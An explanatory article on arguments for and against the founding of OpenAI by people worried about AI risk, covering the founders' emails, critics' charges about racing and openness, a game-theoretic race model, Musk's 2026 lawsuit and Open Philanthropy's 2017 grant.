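# Defenses of OpenAI's Founding by People Worried About AI Risk

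## What OpenAI's founders set out to do and what they are accused of

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Several of its founders had said they feared what advanced AI might do. The AI-risk community is a loose group of researchers, funders and writers who share that fear. They think advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and they work or argue to prevent it. Many of them think founding OpenAI was a terrible mistake. Others have defended the founding, or the people who later gave the company money, took jobs there or tried to steer it.

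### The launch

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding in a blog post on 11 December 2015. Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine learning researcher, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. The founding staff also included seven other engineers and scientists. The co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015) mentions that Musk had already committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI.

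Nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and Infosys, pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, which expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* (Higginbotham, 2015) reported the pledge on launch day as an investment by several technology giants.

The founders reasoned that nobody could predict when AI would match people at nearly every intellectual task, a level researchers now usually call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They thought such a system might do enormous good, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". They believed the world would need a leading laboratory, when AGI came within reach, that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest, and that a nonprofit with no shareholders could be that laboratory. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers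 to publish, and would share any patents with the world.

The announcement survives in two versions. On OpenAI's current page, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but the copy in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on launch day, has "as is possible safely". A blogger quoted the wording without "safely" within the week, so the omission is not clearly a much later edit. Neither version includes a research programme for keeping a powerful AI under control. The founders offered a better owner with better motives, and much of the criticism starts from that.

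OpenAI's main rival was DeepMind, a London company led by Demis Hassabis that Google had bought in 2014. Hassabis also wanted Sutskever, and Musk later called the contest for him one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk traced OpenAI's origin to his arguments about AI safety with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In a May 2015 email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and that, if it was coming regardless, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

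The founders now disagree even about the nonprofit form, and each side's account suits its own interests. OpenAI (2024) published a timeline in which Musk questioned the nonprofit form as early as November 2015. Musk testified in April 2026, in his lawsuit against the company, that he could have started OpenAI as a business and chose not to, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*.

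### Yudkowsky's verdict

The harshest judgment comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the early 2000s. In a 2021 Twitter thread about how much esteem billionaires such as Musk deserve, he wrote that the OpenAI launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives mattered nearly as much. By his recollection, the people working on AI had shared a "nascent spirit of cooperation" before the launch.

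He returned to the subject in 2025 on New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's podcast. He said of the day OpenAI launched, "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this", as quoted in Markowitz's newsletter for Big Think.

These remarks make slightly different claims, though people tend to quote them as if they were the same. In his 2021 tweet, Yudkowsky said the launch made things worse. What he told Klein on the podcast is compatible with the launch having been a symptom, the moment when he saw how clever and well-informed people would behave under pressure. A defender who shows that a race to build AGI would have started anyway has gone a long way towards answering the tweet, but has rather confirmed what Yudkowsky said on the podcast.

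### Coordination, openness and speed

At least three separate accusations sit inside the verdict, and a good answer to one can leave the others standing.

The coordination charge is that OpenAI broke up a field small enough to have agreed on caution. Benjamin Hoffman, a writer in the AI-risk community, described the mechanism early on in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). He assumed that alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its designers or users intend, is harder than making the system powerful. A laboratory with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work, but if it has a close rival, both have a reason to hurry. One team fears that the other will release something dangerous and skips some safety steps to get there first, and the other team notices and rushes in turn. In this argument, the newcomer's intentions hardly matter. Hoffman thought that however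 dangerous DeepMind was when it led alone, a credible competitor made it more so.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific version of the charge in June 2025. According to Windows Central, he said Hassabis had planned to reach AGI first with Google's resources and then use the lead to work on safety, but the launch of OpenAI "torpedoed" the plan. This is Kokotajlo's reconstruction of what Hassabis intended. The plan also required everyone else to trust Hassabis, and by the same account Musk, Altman and Sutskever feared he would end up as a dictator with an AGI.

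Yudkowsky calls the cooperation that OpenAI's founding is said to have damaged "nascent", which seems about right. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter on AI for 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Those were real beginnings, but they fall well short of an agreement between laboratories, and nobody can say whether the goodwill would have outlasted the first serious commercial opportunity. Two leading laboratories are certainly harder to coordinate than one. The charge is strongest if DeepMind would have kept its lead for many years, but some of the critics concede that other competitors would probably have emerged.

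The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the charge about openness within six days of the launch. His *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that whatever the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs used by ordinary people would probably restrain the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people does now.

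Alexander thought the founders were worried about the wrong kind of developer. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI until he is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would see the stakes and side with Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. Alexander argued that publishing the research would remove that advantage. If Dr. Good worked out the principles but held back from building the final system, Dr. Amoral could download the principles and build it himself, so the most careless developer in the world would set the pace for everyone.

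He said openness would be the right policy if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because there would then be many systems of roughly equal power and the concern would be who owns them. But if AI improves in a sudden leap, which he called a hard takeoff, or is difficult to control, he argued that distributing it widely gives people nothing they can safely use. As an example of a leap, he imagined an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and has proved one of the great open conjectures of mathematics by February 1. Its makers would learn little about the later system from safety tests on the cow-level one. As evidence that such leaps happen, he cited evolution, which took millions of years to get from cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to people with nuclear weapons.

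Alexander then considered the harms that openness might prevent, such as a monopoly like Microsoft's or the rich having better AI than the poor, and judged none of them comparable to extinction. He only briefly discussed the possibility of a company secretly building an AI stronger than the government, writing that he would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google but could live with rule by Google. Someone who thinks a permanent AI-backed tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction would disagree, and several of the founders seem to have held roughly that view of tyranny.

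Parts of this charge have weakened over time. OpenAI gave up much of its openness. It offered GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, only through a commercial interface, which relieved some of its critics. AI has also improved over years rather than in the single month of Alexander's illustration, though this doesn't settle how fast the last stretch will go. The accusation that remains is mostly that the launch taught a generation of researchers to see publishing as virtuous and holding back as hoarding, and that this norm would be hard to undo when restraint mattered most.

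Critics accuse OpenAI of acceleration, meaning that it brought forward the arrival of dangerous AI and so left less time to prepare. The company certainly did capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Clark (2018), then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told a congressional committee that much of the company's research aimed to push the frontier of what AI can do. By 2021 critics were complaining specifically that OpenAI had shown the world, through its GPT models and its published findings on how performance improves with scale, that larger models trained on more data keep getting better. This, they said, drew in competitors and investors who might otherwise have waited. The same critics usually granted that someone would have shown it eventually, so the size of the harm depends on whether OpenAI did it, say, six months or ten years sooner.

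Hoffman's essay argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, it fed an arms race. If it didn't, the company was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups that worked on alignment directly, as when the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to that date to OpenAI in 2017. Hoffman thought the staff were sincere, and he singled out Paul Christiano, a former housemate, as one of the most careful thinkers on safety he knew. But he couldn't see how frontier research and alignment research made sense together in one organisation. People he talked to had often constructed a case for OpenAI on someone else's behalf, but he had found nobody who would claim, as their own opinion, that OpenAI "as conceived was a good idea". His account isn't a survey, but it suggests that the founding had few open defenders in his circle in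 2017.

### The charge against the AI-risk community itself

A wider accusation also applies to the accusers. In 2021 Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast a view held by the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought that one of the largest effects of concern about AI risk within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Berger didn't say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad, but he said he hadn't seen the community grapple with it much.

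According to Hoffman, Musk was persuaded by the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI risk, but thought for a while that a colony on Mars would serve as a refuge. Hassabis told him that a superintelligent AI would follow people there. Musk then decided that he had to do something on Earth, which led to OpenAI. According to a profile of Yudkowsky in DT Next, some of his younger followers took jobs at OpenAI and Google, but nothing they did there slowed AI down.

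If Yudkowsky is right about OpenAI's launch and Nielsen is right about its origins, the people who first warned about AI risk helped cause what they most regret. This is awkward for them, but it doesn't weaken the arguments about AI risk, since people can respond foolishly to a true warning. It does mean that someone defending OpenAI's founding is sometimes also implicitly defending twenty years of advocacy.

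### What a defender may be defending

Some of OpenAI's defenders defend the decision by Musk, Altman and their colleagues to found it in 2015. Others defend a later decision to fund the company or join it, which is usually easier to defend because the laboratory already existed, with or without that grant or hire. Someone can think the launch was a blunder and still think that a careful researcher did well to take a job there two years later.

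The company's later conduct is also a separate matter. Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks* quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2025 that OpenAI's management is "noticeably worse than the pack", but he added that this made no difference, because the law should shut down every such company alike. Good management would not have made the launch acceptable to him. Bad management in the 2020s also doesn't prove that the founding was wrong in 2015, unless the founders could have seen it coming. The products' effect on the world is separate too, since ChatGPT might have done some good by showing the public what AI can do, whatever one thinks of the people who built it.

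These judgments all compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without OpenAI (or without the particular grant or hire). Calling OpenAI net positive means that its effects, taken together, lowered the total risk from AI relative to the counterfactual. Net negative means that they raised it. People can judge a decision by foresight, based on what could be known when it was made, or by hindsight, based on how it turned out.

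Suppose a driver hears a storm warning for the coast road, takes the mountain road instead, and a rockslide wrecks the car. The trip went badly, but the choice was reasonable at the time if the warning was sound. To say that the choice did harm, we also need to know what happened on the coast road. If the storm brought down a bridge there, the driver might have fared worse on that route.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had not been founded, and it isn't obvious which alternative to consider. Perhaps Sutskever would have stayed at Google and made the leading laboratory stronger. Perhaps Musk's money would have gone to alignment research, or he would have found other partners and started a similar company in 2017. Critics and defenders often disagree about the founding because they compare it with different alternatives without saying so.

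Some of the three charges were also easier to foresee than others. The founders could have weighed the case against openness in December 2015, since Alexander published it within a week of the launch and Levy had put a version of it to them in person. The danger of a race was familiar too. The charge about speed was harder to foresee. Even Hoffman, one of OpenAI's severest critics in 2017, wrote that year that he thought it more likely than not that OpenAI and DeepMind were largely not working on problems highly relevant to superintelligence.

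## A second laboratory to keep Google from controlling AI alone

The oldest defense of OpenAI is the one its founders made to each other while planning it. They thought Google, which owned DeepMind, had most of the talent and computing power needed to build AGI. If Google built it first, the people in charge might be careless with it or use it to gain power over everyone else. A rival laboratory that put the public first would make both outcomes less likely. People who fear AI can make this argument without playing down the danger, as long as they believe nobody could stop AGI from being built.

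### What the founders told each other

Altman made most of this argument in a short email to Musk on 25 May 2015. He wrote that AI was almost certainly coming and that someone other than Google had better build it first, and he asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the fifty or so best researchers would join. He proposed that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, that the staff earn startup-like pay if the project worked, and that the project support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The newsletter Internal Tech Emails copied the exchange from public records in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, and its text matches *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

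That email is about winning, but on 24 June Altman added a different idea. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI, and its purpose would be "individual empowerment". He thought a future in which AI was spread widely looked the safest. By March 2016 Brockman was drafting an answer to a Wired fact checker, saying that many AI agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check.

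These two ideas conflict. A laboratory that hopes to be a better owner of AGI than Google has to build it first, but one that wants a balance of power should be content to keep pace and should help others do the same. Publishing the science was the obvious way to help them, but Sutskever was already backing away from it in January 2016. Someone whose name is redacted in the archive had sent Alexander's essay to Musk, with a warning that OpenAI might be increasing the risk to the world. Sutskever told his colleagues that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", which meant that the public would have to trust OpenAI to share the benefits.

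Musk gave a more personal account in April 2026, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that Page predicted an AI utopia when they met in 2015. Musk thought Page was too casual about the risks, and said that Page responded by calling him a "specieist", someone who puts human beings ahead of future digital minds. Musk told the jury that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

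At the trial, the only evidence for Page's remark was Musk's word, and the story helped his argument that OpenAI began as a charity. The released emails from 2015 and early 2016 discuss Google and DeepMind but don't mention the remark. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Others shared the fear. In an email from the trial record that Tech Emails published, the writer says "so do we" to someone worried about Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". The founders feared Page because, in Musk's telling, he was too relaxed about AI, and Hassabis because he might end up ruling the world with it.

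Their belief that Google was far ahead had some basis. On launch day Musk told the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin". They seem to have worried less about computing power than about talent. Two months later Sutskever wrote that large clusters of machines helped, but that AI was missing key ideas, which came from top people. That same month Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Nobody had built AGI by then, so the founders had more time than he feared, although that doesn't prove his estimate wrong.

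The argument persuaded few people outside OpenAI who wrote about AI risk. Alexander thought rule by Google would be far less bad than extinction. Hoffman and Yudkowsky thought a second competitor made things worse whatever its motives. In an interview covered by Windows Central, Kokotajlo described the founders' reasoning as a wish for a "countervailing force" that would spread the benefits to everybody, but he thinks they ended up wrecking a better plan. It is hard to name a well-known writer on AI risk, independent of OpenAI, who endorsed the whole argument at the time. The premise that it matters who builds AI had wider support. Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, commented in 2022 on Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* that many people there and elsewhere thought this mattered a great deal compared with how soon AI arrives.

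### The race as a mathematical model

Two years before OpenAI's launch, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used a simple model to work out how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

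A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, so a team can gain little by being reckless when µ is large.

A team with no competitors will finish first whatever it does. Lowering *s* would only make a disaster more likely, so the team chooses *s* = 1, and the chance of disaster is zero.

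Suppose the team has a rival, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If both start at a safety level of 0.9, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. It also loses 0.005, because its AI is now slightly more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut. The rival reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, up from zero without a rival. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its safety level alone.

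For *n* competing teams without information, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that comes out higher. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens if each team knows its own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
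| One | any | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These results are awkward for OpenAI's founders, because two teams in this model are sometimes as safe as one but never safer. The results aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the right µ for AI and real safety isn't a single variable.

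Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be disastrous, which in the model means an enmity value, *e*, close to 1. That belief was his reason for wanting a second laboratory, but it also makes a second laboratory most dangerous, because a team that dreads its rival's success will accept more risk to prevent it. Two friendly laboratories would race less dangerously, but Musk would have had less reason to want the second one.

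The effect of openness also depends on enmity. If teams that knew only their own capability reveal it to each other, the risk falls from 56% to 42% in the example with moderate enmity, but rises from 33% to 42% in the hostile example where ability counts for more. These figures cover only what the teams know about each other's progress, not Alexander's worry about handing methods to a careless developer.

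Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage groups to merge. OpenAI's charter later took a similar approach, promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, quoted the clause in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* to show that the company understood the danger of races. A commenter replied that critics had never doubted this and were complaining that OpenAI made the race worse anyway.

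The promise has some value, but it would take effect only when AGI was close, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case. OpenAI was founded because its leaders distrusted DeepMind, yet they would then have to decide that DeepMind, or a laboratory like it, was trustworthy. In March 2026 Hilton added a note to his post saying that many of its claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

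### Dangers the model leaves out

A defender of the founding has to rely on dangers that aren't in the model, and there are at least two serious ones.

Every team in the model knows how risky its AI is and wants to avoid a disaster. A real monopolist might think the danger was science fiction and take few precautions even without a rival. If Musk's account is accurate, this was a fair worry about Page. It was a weaker worry about Hassabis, who ran DeepMind and, on Kokotajlo's account, hoped to use a lead for safety work. It also isn't obvious how a competitor would make a careless company more careful. OpenAI could beat the company, hire away its staff or set an example that embarrassed it into doing better. But simply being close behind would give the company another reason to hurry.

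Misuse is the stronger point. In the model, the outcome is good once someone builds an AI that works as intended. But if a small group controls an AI that can overpower every government, the result might be a permanent tyranny even if the AI works as intended. Someone who thinks this is likely could reasonably accept some extra risk of an accident to prevent it.

How much extra accident risk a second laboratory can justify depends on how much it reduces the chance of misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind alone would cause no accident but would have a 20% chance of misusing AGI to establish a tyranny. Suppose also that OpenAI would have a 10% chance of doing so if it won the race, and that each company is equally likely to win. If tyranny and an accident are equally bad, founding OpenAI reduces the total danger only if the race adds less than about a 6% chance of an accident.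 That limit rises to about 11% if OpenAI would never misuse AGI. Even then, a race with a 50% chance of an accident would be justified only if DeepMind had more than a two-thirds chance of misusing AGI.

The gain is so small because one company still ends up in control, and the second laboratory only changes the odds of which one. The argument is much stronger in the slow, controllable world where Alexander thought openness would be right, because then nobody may be able to dominate the rest. It is weakest if AI advances in a sudden leap, the scenario that most worried the AI-risk community in 2015. Sutskever said much the same about openness when he answered the warning in January 2016, since he took Alexander's objection to be about a hard takeoff.

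The founders also had to make sure their own laboratory wouldn't concentrate power. Altman's first plan, in June 2015, was for a foundation to own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In November he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Both ideas show he had thought about the problem, but a committee of five rich Americans, chosen by one of them, is poorly suited to preventing a few people from controlling AGI.

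Within three years of OpenAI's founding, Musk tried to take control of it. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), he proposed in early 2018 that he take a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or that Tesla absorb OpenAI. He had warned most loudly about one mind ruling the world, yet he asked for personal control of the laboratory meant to prevent it. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever refused, which is some credit to them.

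### Whether there was any cooperation to destroy

The coordination charge depends on there having been some cooperation for OpenAI to break up. In his 2022 comment, Christiano called the idea of a cooperative DeepMind-only situation "relatively flimsy". He has close ties to the company, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board, but he also criticised OpenAI in the same comment for speeding up AI.

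The founders' emails give some support to both sides. They show that DeepMind was never the only lab competing for researchers. In February 2016 Brockman listed what other companies were paying the people OpenAI wanted. Facebook's AI laboratory had made one of the founding researchers a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year and was paying another recruit $800,000. Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman rated among the two best scientists OpenAI didn't have, worked at Google Brain, a Google group separate from DeepMind. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google or Facebook were spending.

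A critic can answer that hiring the same people is different from racing to build AGI, and that DeepMind was the company most openly trying to build it. The emails also show that a rivalry began soon after the launch. On the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. By February, Musk wanted a "high sense of urgency" and a significant achievement within six to nine months. This is recognisably the hurry that *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* described the following year, although there was not yet a dangerous system on which anyone could skip safety tests.

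I think "flimsy" is a fair word for an arrangement that depended on Google's patience and on everyone trusting Hassabis. Musk and Altman had stopped trusting him or Google months before they launched OpenAI. But even fragile goodwill is worth protecting if nothing better is available, and the founders don't seem to have tried very hard. In their released emails from 2015, they don't discuss approaching DeepMind about shared limits. Altman was considering a letter about regulation, but he proposed waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. The letter might have failed if he had sent it first, but waiting meant he would be asking for limits on a race he had just entered.

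### The trial in 2026

Musk's lawsuit made many of these emails public, but the court didn't decide who was right about the founding. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The deadlines for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, and he didn't sue until 2024.

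The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jurors answered only questions about the statute of limitations, the law that sets the deadline for suing. They did not rule on Musk's allegations. A verdict on those allegations wouldn't have settled the argument about AI risk either, because whether Altman and Brockman kept their promises to Musk doesn't determine whether starting a second laboratory in 2015 was wise or whether it started a disastrous race.

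Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, thinks courts rarely consider appeals on such findings because the rule is usually clear. The appeal that International Business Times described as under way in late July is in a separate lawsuit, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centers.

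### Five companies instead of one

Google didn't end up controlling AI alone. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, at least, now compete in America to build the most capable general AI systems, and China also has strong developers. Anthropic and xAI both grew out of quarrels within OpenAI, which its founders had wanted to be a public-spirited counterweight to Google. Dario Amodei and other staff left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

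In the race model, going from two hostile teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% if µ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability. The risk instead falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five if each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and µ is 5, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. A defender could hope that skill also counts for far more than recklessness in AI. But today's companies publish test results and release products, so they know a good deal about each other, and with that much information extra teams always add to the danger in the model.

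Access to AI is more dispersed than it would be under the monopoly that Musk and Altman feared. Anyone can use a chatbot from several competing companies, and no single company can set the terms for everyone. Control over what the companies build seems less dispersed. Zvi (2025), in *AI #132 Part 2*, wrote that Zuckerberg alone controls Meta and that xAI follows Musk's whims. If a few people run each of five companies, more people control AI than before, but the public still has no control over it.

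Radford Neal, a commenter on that post, thought personal control might even be an advantage. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk wants to die, so either might stop in a crisis, whereas an ordinary corporate bureaucracy might have nobody able to change course. That is possible, but the man in charge would have to recognise the crisis in time and stop while four other companies kept going.

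## Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant and its seat on the board

Once OpenAI had launched, people who feared advanced AI could either stay away from it or get close enough to influence it. Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, chose to seek influence. In March 2017 it recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board.

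A defender of the grant only has to show that Karnofsky's presence on the board made OpenAI safer by enough to outweigh any speedup the money caused.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its money

In its public explanation of the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that supporting OpenAI would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, for close study of the policy problems AI might bring, and for high-quality basic research.

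OpenAI originally asked for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support plus the partnership. OpenAI could therefore spend the $30 million on anything it liked, including advancing the state of the art, which took up most of its effort at the time.

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company that was openly trying to build transformative AI, was doing leading research and employed some of the best people. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It expected such companies to strongly influence whether researchers could do useful safety work in industry and whether anyone took that work seriously. It also expected them to help shape policy if powerful AI began to look close.

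Open Philanthropy admitted that it couldn't plan well for events ten or more years away. A particular line of research might turn out irrelevant, but a good relationship with an important laboratory would be useful in many futures. It also thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. This was its main explanation for giving OpenAI so much more than it had given anyone else in the field.

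The two organisations had disagreed about OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce or increase the danger, for example increasing it if laboratories needed to keep a breakthrough secret to prevent accidents or misuse. It listed Alexander's essay against openness among its sources. By March 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it expected new ones. It counted the two organisations' different starting assumptions as a reason for the partnership, since people with the same values and different hunches can correct each other. That reasoning depends on shared values, and Open Philanthropy could say only that OpenAI's leaders appeared to share its own.

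At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also written that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for a close relationship, largely because of its technical advisors' views. It didn't say which advisors it meant, so two OpenAI employees may have helped persuade it to choose OpenAI.

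Few people understood both AI and its dangers in 2017, and many of them knew each other. Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety groups before deciding. But the most important question was whether OpenAI's leaders could be trusted, and Karnofsky's housemates were badly placed to answer it independently.

### Whether the money sped OpenAI up

Moskovitz later defended the grant in comments on a forum for effective altruists. He thought some critics wrongly believed the money had helped create OpenAI, and he put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". This part of his defense is easy to accept, since OpenAI had announced itself fifteen months before the grant.

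He had looked back at messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky about what would have happened without the grant. He thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised money from investors before 2019, though its first donors might have given more instead. If he is right, the grant let OpenAI stay a nonprofit for longer. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had "actually slowed acceleration by participating" and doubted that it had added any.

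The more careful critics thought an OpenAI with less money might have made slower progress or accepted worse terms from someone else, not that it would never have existed. The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts the total near $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered almost a third of that.

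The grant was also a bigger share of OpenAI's donations than the launch announcement suggested. It was 3% of the $1 billion that the founders announced, but more than a fifth of the roughly $133 million that OpenAI actually received, according to later press reports. Moskovitz argued that OpenAI could have drawn on the original pledges, including Musk's, if it had needed to. This looks like the weakest part of his defense, because Musk left the board in February 2018 and gave $38 million in total.

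One participant in the discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. With no other money, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success. If OpenAI already had $103 million, the extra $30 million would raise its chance from about 64% to 74%. If it already had $1 billion, it would almost certainly succeed without the grant.

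Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI company that did only research for most of its life, and had watched it raise money several times. He said it needed some small milestones and an investor who got excited about the story. Without the grant, OpenAI would have had to find another $30 million at some price, which is much easier than convincing Microsoft to invest $1 billion at once.

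He is probably right. OpenAI employed some of the most sought-after researchers in the world, and rich people had been interested in it from the start. But this argument weakens the rest of the defense, because the easier it was for OpenAI to find money elsewhere, the less reason it had to listen to a donor. Moskovitz remembered Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", so Altman probably wouldn't have changed his plans to keep a donor.

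### A slightly faster race for a slightly safer company

In 2023 a more enthusiastic defender wrote on the same forum that the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best ever, judged by the good that wouldn't have happened without it. He thought the board seat had, at a low price, made OpenAI easier to influence and already led it to put more emphasis on alignment.

A critic answered that the defender had left out acceleration, and that if the grant had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race, it could have done a great deal of harm. The defender replied that making the race 0.001% faster in exchange for making OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be an amazingly good trade. But he added that the answer depended heavily on the exact numbers, and that the real speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%. The critic guessed that at 0.1% the harm would outweigh the benefit,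 but was very unsure.

If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 20 years, a race that is 0.001% faster would bring it forward by less than two hours, and one that is 0.1% faster would bring it forward by about a week.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each lost year of preparation adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. The benefit depends on what "5% more focused" means. If 10% of OpenAI's staff work on alignment, it could mean that the share rises to 15%, or only to 10.5%. Suppose the larger increase lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and the smaller one by 0.01.

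| Speed-up | Time lost out of 20 years | Risk added by lost time | Total risk if focus removes 0.1 point | Total risk if focus removes 0.01 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | under 2 hours | 0.0004 points | falls | falls |
| 0.1% | 7 days | 0.04 points | falls | rises |
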